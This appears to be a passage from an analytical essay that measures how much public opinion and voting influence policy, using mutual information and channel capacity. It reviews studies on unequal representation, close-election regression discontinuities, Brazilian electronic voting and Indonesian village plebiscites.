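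Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that the proposals middle-income citizens like most are usually the ones the affluent like most, so there is less room for unequal representation than people think. Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that citizens who win because the affluent agree with them may benefit from a decision without causing it. Gilens is right under the definition of empowerment, because if the affluent changed their minds, those citizens would start to lose and their own preferences would make no difference.

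### Why selecting disagreements can mislead

One remedy is to study only the proposals on which the groups differ. Gilens's book *Affluence and Influence* (2012) examined those where support at the 10th and 90th income percentiles differed by more than ten percentage points. Support among the affluent predicted adoption with a coefficient of 0.46, and support among the poor with a coefficient of 0.02.

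Enns's main finding is that this selection can create the difference. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of proposal. The affluent like the first kind more than the poor do, and it averages 40% support among the poor and a 40% adoption rate. The poor like the second kind more than the affluent do, and it averages 60% support among the poor and a 30% adoption rate. Within each kind, ten more points of support from the poor raise the adoption rate by five points. If support among the poor has a standard deviation of ten points within each kind, the best-fit line through all the proposals is flat, and the poor appear to have no influence. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

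When Enns allowed each kind of policy its own baseline adoption rate, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He also simulated a government that responded equally to both groups. Applied to the simulated data, the original method gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as in the real data.

Enns also removed the paradox by discarding proposals until both kinds had the same distribution of support. But in a simulated government that responded only to the affluent, this method still gave a coefficient of 0.31 for the poor, because their opinions were so closely correlated with those of the affluent. He reports the same problem for the method with separate baselines. Enns concludes that the data do not show whether policy responds to the poor or ignores them.

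In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much, since proposals that the affluent like more still pass more often. Enns answered that a higher baseline is not responsiveness, and may not be an advantage when most of the affluent oppose the proposal. If greater support among the affluent causes a higher adoption rate, however, it counts as a capacity to influence policy whether it appears as a slope or as a jump. The harder problem is that the jump may not be causal, because organised interests or the very rich may favour the same proposals.

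The very rich are missing from Gilens and Page's data, in which the affluent group had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page argue that this group's views can stand in for those of the very rich because, in a 2011 survey, the top 2% of earners agreed much more closely with the top 10% (a correlation of 0.91) than with the average respondent (0.69). Enns compared the general public with a sample of Chicago-area multimillionaires on 66 questions and found a correlation of 0.67. If that correlation held for the 1,779 proposals, the correlation between the views of the affluent and those of multimillionaires could be at most 0.88, lower than the 0.94 between the affluent and average citizens.

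Treating the public as one group avoids most of this difficulty, because its opinions are nearly uncorrelated with the positions of interest groups. Enns takes this approach and finds that policy follows both. His coefficient is 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Converting correlations to bits

If opinion and policy both vary along a scale and together follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, their mutual information is

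$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2).$$

A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.07 bits, 0.5 gives 0.21 and 0.9 gives 1.20. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with normally distributed noise. If only one of the two variables is normal, the result is a lower bound on the true value, and if neither is, it can be too high. For example, the first town's votes, when evenly split, have a correlation of 0.6 with the council's decisions, for which the formula gives 0.32 bits instead of the true 0.278. The result also doesn't depend on the sign of the correlation, so a government that always did the opposite of what people wanted would score as high as one that always did what they wanted.

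For weak relationships, the formula works reasonably well even with a yes-or-no outcome. In Gilens and Page's data, average citizens' support alone explains 3.1% of the variation in policy adoption, which converts to 0.02 bits. Affluent citizens' support alone explains 4.9%, or 0.04 bits, and the full model explains 7.4%, or 0.06 bits.

These figures reflect how much opinion happened to vary, so even without confounding they give only effective empowerment. If the correlation is 0.5 and policy responds to opinion in a fixed way, halving the spread of opinion lowers the information from 0.21 to 0.06 bits, and doubling the spread raises it to 0.61 bits.

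Enns's model of the general public shows that effective empowerment can be far below capacity. With interest groups at the midpoint of their scale, the model predicts a 12% chance of adoption for the least popular proposals in the data and 71% for the most popular. If public opinion caused this difference, the capacity would be 0.29 bits, more than ten times the 0.02 bits above. Most proposals fall well between those extremes of popularity, so opinion mostly varies over a small part of the range.

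### Opinion shaped by elites

Officials, interest groups and the media also try to change what the public wants. If they succeed and get their preferred policies by other means, opinion will match policy without influencing it. Suppose their positions have a correlation of 0.7 with both public opinion and policy, and nothing else connects opinion to policy. Opinion and policy will then have a correlation of 0.49, which would be counted as 0.20 bits of influence even though the public has none.

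Gilens and Page acknowledge that such persuasion could explain why average citizens and the affluent agree so often, but they argue that it can't have inflated their estimate of average citizens' influence by much, because that estimate is almost zero. This argument doesn't apply to studies that do find a response. A campaign that moved a state's voters one year and its legislators the next would look like responsiveness in a lagged model, and Enns's estimate for the general public is open to the same objection.

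Persuasion can also work through the public. If a broadcaster determined what people wanted and legislators followed the polls, public opinion would cause policy, but the broadcaster would be making the decisions, like the adviser whose recommendations a person always follows.

Dated records of what party leaders, lobbyists and news outlets said before each poll would help separate these cases. A researcher could look for changes in opinion that no campaign preceded, such as a reaction to a local flood, and see whether policy followed those too. If policy followed only the changes that elites had promoted, the case for public influence would be much weaker.

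### Errors in measured opinion

Polls measure opinion with error, which usually makes its influence on policy look smaller than it is. If 30% of the variation in measured opinion is random error, a true correlation of 0.6 with policy appears as 0.5, and the estimate falls from 0.32 to 0.21 bits. Better polling can therefore look like growing influence. Caughey and Warshaw report an increase in responsiveness, which is convincing only to the extent that their model accounts for sparser polling in the early decades.

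When one model estimates the influence of two groups, some of the influence of the group with the noisier measure tends to be attributed to the other. Gilens and Page believe they measured average citizens' preferences more directly than those of economic elites, so they expect the true influence of elites to be larger than they found. Errors common to both groups' measures are a more serious problem because a modest change in the assumed error can reverse the sign of a result, as the table of correlations showed.

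The choice of questions causes another error, because pollsters ask about proposals that somebody has already put forward. Gilens and Page's list is wider than what Congress seriously considers, but it can't include ideas that never became prominent enough for a survey. If powerful groups keep popular ideas off the agenda altogether, the records will overstate the public's influence. More polls about existing proposals won't fix this failure of overlap.

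### Whether preferences are choices

Empowerment requires freely chosen actions, and people don't freely choose their preferences. They can't decide to want a higher fuel tax in order to see what the government does, and achieving the 0.29 bits above would require the public to strongly favor or oppose proposals on demand. If a propagandist set public opinion from outside, the resulting capacity would measure the propagandist's empowerment rather than the public's.

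Preferences are still informative if they affect policy only through what people do, such as voting, answering polls, donating or protesting. The extra noisy step from preferences to actions can't add information, so preferences can't influence policy more than those actions do. An unconfounded estimate based on preferences would then be a lower bound on the influence of those actions. The bound could be very low, since many people who hold an opinion never act on it.

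For Kulveit and colleagues' concern about gradual disempowerment, the link from preferences to policy may matter more than the capacity of the actions. Records of actions would let researchers study both. One study that Enns cites compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of rich and poor neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and did not find that poorer residents had less representation. Referendum results have the advantage of recording real decisions, although voters may have followed a campaign's lead. Enns also recommends linking donations to legislators' behaviour, and running field experiments and audit studies, in which researchers contact officials while varying who appears to be asking. Researchers set the input in these experiments, which removes confounding, but the outcome is usually an official's reply or a meeting, which falls far short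 of a change in the law.

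## Natural experiments as substitutes for intervention

Researchers cannot set a country's votes to see how its government responds, but they can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an event or rule outside their control varies a choice nearly at random. This removes confounding without requiring them to list every common cause of the choice and the outcome. However, most natural experiments vary a choice between only two options, and only in some cases.

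### Cutoffs and instruments

Regression discontinuity relies on a rule with a sharp cutoff. In a two-party race, a candidate with 50.1% of the vote takes office and a candidate with 49.9% does not, although the districts behind these results may be almost identical. Researchers fit one curve to the outcomes below the cutoff and another to those above it, and measure the gap where the curves meet. With $X$ for a party's vote share and $c$ for the cutoff,

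$$p(s'|do(\text{win}), X=c) = \lim_{x \downarrow c} p(s'|X=x), \qquad p(s'|do(\text{lose}), X=c) = \lim_{x \uparrow c} p(s'|X=x).$$

The design only requires that the outcomes that would follow a win, and those that would follow a loss, vary smoothly with the vote share near the cutoff. As Argote and Navia (2018) point out in *Do Voters Affect Policies?*, narrow winners and losers need not be alike in every respect. If the smoothness condition holds, the design gives two rows of the interventional channel for cases at the cutoff, but none for a district where one party gets 80% of the vote.

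An instrument is something that shifts the choice at random and affects the outcome only through the choice. Suppose a lottery decides whether "yes" or "no" comes first on a town's ballot paper. Towns vote yes 50% of the time when "yes" comes first and 30% of the time otherwise. If the order never pushes a town the other way, it tips the result in 20% of votes, and economists call these cases compliers. Their row of the channel is

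$$p(s'|do(\text{yes}), \text{complier}) = \frac{p(\text{yes}, s'|\text{yes first}) - p(\text{yes}, s'|\text{no first})}{p(\text{yes}|\text{yes first}) - p(\text{yes}|\text{no first})}.$$

Suppose that a yes vote followed by adoption occurs 41% of the time when "yes" comes first and 25% of the time otherwise. Dividing the difference by the compliers' 20% share of votes gives their adoption rate after a yes, $0.16/0.20 = 0.8$. If a no vote followed by adoption occurs 5% of the time when "yes" comes first and 9% otherwise, the same calculation gives a rate of 0.2 after a no. The compliers therefore have the same capacity as the first town, 0.278 bits. The lottery provides no such estimate for the other 80% of votes, which would have had the same result in either order.

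### Do voters affect policies or only elect them?

Voters can influence policy by choosing between candidates with fixed positions, or by making candidates change their positions to win. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, tried to separate these two effects in elections to the US House of Representatives between 1946 and 1995. They measured positions using scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that rates each member from 0 to 100 on about 20 important votes per Congress.

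A party that narrowly wins a seat has an advantage at the next election, because incumbents tend to win. If candidates adjust to their chances, a Democrat defending a seat can afford to be more liberal than a Democrat trying to take one from a Republican. Lee and colleagues therefore looked at the voting record of whoever won the next election. In 915 races where the Democrat got between 48% and 52% of the vote, a Democratic win raised the later score by 21.2 points. They split this total into two parts:

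$$\underbrace{21.2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{47.6 \times 0.48}_{\text{elect: } 22.8} + \underbrace{(-1.6)}_{\text{affect}}.$$

The voting records of narrowly elected Democrats and Republicans differed by 47.6 points, and a narrow win raised a party's chance of winning the next election by 0.48. The product of these two numbers accounts for the whole effect, so candidates do not seem to have changed their positions. Two other measures of voting records, including one based on all roll-call votes, gave almost the same result. In separate estimates for presidential and midterm election years, the "affect" part, which is due to candidates changing their positions, was −0.1 and −2.5 points, with standard errors of about three points, so a change of a few points remains possible.

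A Senate study with nearly the same title, *Do voters affect or elect policies?* (2011), finds a similar result with this method but argues that the method is biased. It finds that senators moderate their positions before their next election, which they would have no reason to do if voters could not affect policy. It also finds that junior senators prefer to vote more extremely than senior ones, regardless of their electoral strength. Candidates who take a seat from the other party are newcomers, so this tendency hides any moderation that their weaker electoral position causes.

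This bias could be large enough to matter. About a quarter of the narrowly won House seats changed party at the next election. If newcomers voted five points further from the centre just because they were new, the estimated response would be too low by roughly 2.5 points or more, which is larger in magnitude than the −1.6 that Lee and colleagues found. The corrected Senate estimates better support the idea that competition moderates candidates.

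Argote and Navia looked for convergence between candidates' positions in Chile. Two large coalitions usually won one seat each in the two-seat districts, so candidates competed mainly against their own coalition partners. In 383 races and 3,741 legislative votes, narrow winners from different parties in the same coalition did not vote alike. This is evidence against complete convergence, but Lee and colleagues explain that candidates can move towards the voters without becoming identical. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether voters affect positions at all.

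### Are close races random?

Caughey and Sekhon (2011), in *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, challenged the use of close House races as experiments. Between 1942 and 2008, narrow winners had more money and experience than narrow losers, more often had the advantage of incumbency, and were usually the candidates whom *Congressional Quarterly* had predicted to win. The differences were even larger in the closest races. If the party that already holds a seat tends to win close races, the districts that Democrats barely win may already have been more Democratic than those they barely lose.

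Lee and colleagues had checked for earlier differences. Before the close race, the scores of representatives from the two groups of districts differed by 3.5 points, with a standard error of 5.6. The difference is not statistically significant, but the estimate is compatible with a gap of up to about 14 points, which is two thirds of the effect they wanted to explain.

The problem seems to be specific to the House in recent decades. *On the validity of the regression discontinuity design for estimating electoral effects* examined more than 40,000 close races, including House races in other periods; statewide, state legislative and mayoral races in the United States; and elections in nine other countries. None of these other settings had the same pattern. The study also casts doubt on the proposed explanations for incumbents' success in close House races. Regression discontinuity is therefore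 more credible for most elections than for the ones Lee and colleagues used.

### From legislators to state policy

A representative's voting record measures policy only indirectly. In 1948, Ohio's Democrats won the governorship and both houses of the legislature but passed no major new liberal policies. In 2012, North Carolina's Republicans completed a similar takeover and then cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax and tightened restrictions on abortion. Caughey, Warshaw and Xu (2015), in the working paper *The Policy Effects of the Partisan Composition of State Government*, use these cases to ask how much party control affects policy. Their outcome is Caughey and Warshaw's annual score of how liberal each state's policies are.

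For governors, they used the vote share, as in a House race. A majority in a state house depends on many races, so they measured how far the minority party was from winning enough of them. If that party was two seats short and lost its two closest races by 3% and 4%, the distance is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. The table gives the estimated effect of a narrow Democratic win on the change in the policy score, with 95% intervals.

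| | First year after the election | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 0.022 (−0.020 to 0.065) | 0.046 (−0.004 to 0.096) |
| State house majority | 0.051 (0.009 to 0.094) | 0.063 (0.013 to 0.114) |

One point on this scale corresponds to about 14 percentage points in the share of policies on which a state has the liberal option, so even the largest effect in the table is less than one percentage point. The table reports averages over time, and the effects are clear only for elections since 1990. Caughey and colleagues suggest that earlier candidates of the two parties were closer together and cared less about policy. They also note that the effects remain small compared with the gap between the parties' legislative voting records, so much of the difference between legislators is not reflected in the law.

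### Converting an effect to bits

Suppose two inputs are equally likely, and the outcome follows a normal distribution whose average is $d$ standard deviations higher after one input than after the other. Mutual information is the average divergence of each row from the overall outcome distribution. When $d$ is small, the overall distribution is almost normal with its average halfway between the two, so each row is $d/2$ standard deviations from it. Two normal distributions with the same spread whose averages differ by $m$ standard deviations have a divergence of $m^2/2$ nats. Setting $m = d/2$ and converting to bits gives

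$$I \approx \frac{d^2}{8\ln 2}.$$

| Shift $d$ (standard deviations) | Approximation (bits) | Exact value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

Halving the size of an effect cuts the information it carries to a quarter, so effects that social scientists consider respectably large often amount to a few hundredths of a bit.

The result depends heavily on which standard deviation one uses. In a typical year, states' policy scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9. By that measure, the first-year effect of a Democratic house majority, 0.051, is 0.06 standard deviations, or 0.0006 bits. But that spread includes differences between states that residents already know about. Caughey and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts each year's score from the two previous years, party control, and fixed differences between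 states and between years. It leaves 1.3% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11. Relative to this unexplained variation, the same effect is 0.45 standard deviations, or 0.036 bits.

The second figure better reflects what an election changes, given a state's recent policies, but it is still very uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect corresponds to a range from 0.001 to 0.11 bits, which is wide because squaring the effect magnifies its relative error. Squaring also makes the estimate too high on average, as sampling noise did in earlier sections. Subtracting the squared standard error from the squared effect to correct for this lowers the estimate from 0.036 to about 0.030 bits.

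An average effect is enough only if the outcomes are normal and the choice shifts them without changing their shape. Suppose one town's vote raises the chance of adoption from 45% to 55%, and another's raises it from 0% to 10%. The average effect is ten percentage points in both towns, but the capacities are 0.007 and 0.055 bits. The second town's capacity is higher because any adoption there proves that the vote was yes. A choice can also change how unpredictable an outcome is without changing its average, as in the earlier example of a council that tosses a coin after a no vote.

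Researchers could use the same designs to estimate the whole outcome distribution. They would replace the policy score with a variable that is 1 if the score is below a chosen level and 0 otherwise, estimate the gap at the cutoff, and repeat this for many levels. This gives both rows of the channel instead of only the difference between their averages. The method is limited by the number of cases near the cutoff, because estimating two complete distributions takes far more of them than estimating a rough average.

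### Electronic voting in Brazil

Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, studied a change that made more people's votes count. Until 1994, Brazilians voted by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, although 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. The electronic machines that replaced these ballots showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters about invalid numbers. In 1998 there were too few machines for the whole country, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. The electoral authority chose this cutoff that year but applied it to registrations from 1996, so municipalities had little chance to manipulate which side of it they fell on.

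At the cutoff, electronic voting raised the share of valid votes in state legislature elections by 12 percentage points, from 78%, without changing turnout. There was no such gap in 1994, when everyone voted on paper, or in 2002, when everyone used the machines. The increase was 15 to 18 points in municipalities with high illiteracy and 9 to 11 points in the others. Left-wing parties also gained votes, although this result was less robust.

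The effect on valid votes can be interpreted as a change in channel capacity. If a fraction $e$ of ballots is lost at random and the rest are counted correctly, the channel from a voter's intention to the recorded vote has a capacity of $1-e$ bits when there are two candidates. Under these assumptions, the machines raised this capacity from 0.78 to 0.90 bits at the cutoff. The true gain was larger for people who had trouble with paper ballots and smaller for those who did not. Some invalid votes were deliberate protests, so the calculation overstates how many votes were lost.

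The 1998 election chose state and federal officials but no municipal ones, so Fujiwara looked for policy effects at the state level, using a second design that compares how quickly states switched to the machines. In a state where 80% of voters lived in municipalities above the cutoff, 80% switched between 1994 and 1998 and the other 20% by 2002. In a state where only 20% did, 20% switched in the first period and 80% in the second. If the machines caused a change in policy, it should have come sooner in the first state than in the second.

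Health care spending followed this pattern. Fujiwara estimates that a full switch to electronic voting raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, or about a third. Among mothers who had not completed primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points (standard error 4 points). Low-weight births in this group fell by 0.5 points, from an average of 7.7%. More educated mothers, who relied less on public health care, had no comparable change. These estimates come from only 27 states, but another cause would have to follow the same unusual timing to explain them.

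This is good evidence that poorer people's votes influenced an outcome that mattered to them, but it does not provide a capacity for those voters. The electoral authority chose the machines, so a channel from voting technology to health spending would measure the authority's influence. The study compares counting some people's votes with discarding them. Estimating the voters' capacity would also require knowing what the states would have done if the same people had voted differently.

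One could treat the machines as an instrument for valid votes. In the state data, a full switch raised valid votes by about 10 points and health care's budget share by 3.4 points, which implies that each extra point of valid votes raised that share by about a third of a point. This estimate is correct only if the machines affected spending through valid votes alone. Fujiwara warns against similar calculations of the effect of spending on infant health, because the newly counted votes may have changed other policies. The study also does not establish whether voters elected different politicians or changed the behaviour of existing ones.

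### Changing the decision rule in Indonesia

A true experiment can vary how a community decides. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) studied 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing infrastructure projects to propose for funding. Each village proposed one general project and one chosen by women. Olken randomly assigned 32 villages to choose at the usual meetings, which about 48 people attended on average, and 17 to hold plebiscites, in which an average of 807 people voted.

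The plebiscites hardly changed the type of general project. Roads and bridges made up 59% of general projects in plebiscite villages and 61% in the others. Villages that held a plebiscite more often placed women's projects in poorer hamlets. They also appeared to choose more roads and fewer irrigation systems for these projects, but the published percentages imply only about 0.045 bits of mutual information between the decision rule and the type of women's project. With four project types and 49 villages, chance alone would produce about 0.044 bits on average.

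Two rules can produce similar outcomes but give villagers different amounts of influence. If the people at the meeting and the rest of the village both want a road, either rule will produce one, but if the rest of the village wanted something else, the outcome might change only under the plebiscite. Comparing influence therefore requires data on how the outcome varies with what villagers want. Olken asked villagers to rank the types of project and tested whether their rankings predicted the choice better in plebiscite villages. The estimate pointed in that direction but was about the same size as its standard error, so the experiment does not establish whether plebiscites gave villagers more influence.

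Villagers were much more satisfied with the plebiscites. The share who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and satisfaction rose even for general projects, whose types had barely changed. A survey that asks people whether a decision reflected their wishes may therefore be a poor measure of how much they influenced it.

One village head had planned to use his influence at the meeting to get a project for Hamlet Five, a part of the village. When he learned that there would be a plebiscite, he persuaded the voters of Hamlet Four to support Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby for a road for them later. The recorded outcome was the one he had wanted, but an estimate based only on this year's project would miss the promise he made to get it.

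### From a local effect to a capacity

Across close races, the winner varies while the votes stay nearly constant. Estimating voters' influence requires connecting votes to winners and winners to policy. If votes affected policy only through who won, the capacity from votes to policy could not exceed the capacity from winners to policy, because a further step cannot add information. A small effect of the winner on policy would then prove that voters had little influence.

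Officials who anticipate voters' reactions break this chain. Suppose voters either want a new hospital or don't, and both candidates always promise what the voters want and keep the promise. Who wins then makes no difference to policy, so a regression discontinuity would correctly estimate an effect of zero. Yet the voters have one bit of influence, because they decide whether the hospital gets built. Evidence from the House rules out such complete convergence, but partial adaptation is enough to invalidate the upper bound. In the long record of opinion and policy in the American states, party control accounts for only a fraction of policy's response to opinion, which suggests that adaptation is important.

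A rise in the effect of party control could therefore mean that voters gained influence or lost it. Caughey and colleagues found almost no effect before 1990 and a clear one afterwards. Voters may have gained influence because their choice of party began to matter more. Or they may have lost influence because officials stopped adapting to opinion, which left choosing the party as voters' main way to change policy. The estimates from close races are the same in both cases.

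The same estimates do give a lower bound. Voters could produce a vote share of either 50.5% or 49.5%, and the design estimates what follows each input. If the voters can act as a bloc, their capacity is at least that of this two-input channel, which is about 0.036 bits for control of a state house if the estimate is right. Including landslides, other candidates and other demands as inputs could only increase that capacity. The bound applies to states and years in which control was close. In a state where one party always wins easily, the effect of the other party's rule might be larger, smaller or impossible to predict from close contests.

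### When the response changes too

Even if the rows of a channel are right for every choice people have made so far, they may be wrong for the choices that would achieve its capacity. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about forecasting the effects of economic policy. People base their decisions on the policies they expect, so a relationship measured under one policy can stop holding when the government adopts another. In this case, the public would change its behaviour and officials would adjust to it.

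The formula for capacity leaves this adjustment out. It varies the distribution of choices, $p$, while keeping the table of responses, $W$, fixed. If officials adapt to how people usually choose, the table itself depends on $p$, and the most that people can achieve is

$$\max_p I(p, W_p) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \max_p I(p, W).$$

The cautious town described earlier votes yes 5% of the time and has a calculated capacity of 0.278 bits. Each adopted proposal costs money, so suppose the adoption rate after a yes vote falls steadily from 80% as yes votes become more common, reaching 50% when half the votes are yes. Voting yes half the time would then give only 0.07 bits. The town could get at most about 0.13 bits, by voting yes about a quarter of the time.

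Adaptation can also increase influence. Officials who ignore a group that rarely votes may start to pay attention when it votes in large numbers. A study that changes whether only a few members vote would miss this response, because the officials would have no reason to change their strategy.

Two of the studies bear on how people adjust to a new voting system. In most of Olken's villages, the list of possible projects was fixed before anyone knew which villages would hold a plebiscite. In North Sumatra, villagers knew beforehand, and plebiscite villages there proposed more roads, which were popular, and fewer water and sanitation projects. A permanent switch to plebiscites would allow this kind of adjustment everywhere. Fujiwara's estimates of health spending already include some adjustment, because the voting machines added many voters across a whole state at once and politicians had up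 to four years to respond. However, there are few states to compare.

### Designs with more inputs

A design with $k$ inputs can show at most $\log_2 k$ bits of influence, so most of the designs above could show at most one bit. Researchers could raise this limit by combining close elections for different offices. If a state's races for governor and for control of its house were both close, there would be four possible inputs, but few states have two such close races in the same year. Chile's former electoral system also allowed combinations, since a district could have a close contest within each of its two coalitions.

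Close referendums would provide an input closer to policy, because they vary a decision instead of the person who makes it. Researchers could study these referendums across different issues to learn which decisions governments carry out, delay or reverse, but they would still learn little about issues that never reach a ballot.

Experiments could vary public demand more directly. Researchers might run campaigns of several randomly assigned intensities that encourage people to contact their council about a proposal, then record what each council does. Assigning whole towns to each intensity would capture some of the councils' adaptation, especially if the campaigns lasted several years. Researchers could also randomize the decision rule, as in Olken's design, and estimate a separate channel for each rule. They could then compare how much influence people have under meetings and plebiscites,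 even if the two usually produce the same projects.

All of these designs need many cases when influence is weak. With two equally common inputs and normal noise, a randomized experiment needs about $5.7/I$ cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an influence of $I$ bits at the usual 5% significance level, or about 160 towns for 0.036 bits and 570 for 0.01 bits. Each additional input needs its own cases, and a regression discontinuity needs more cases than an experiment because it uses only the ones near the cutoff.
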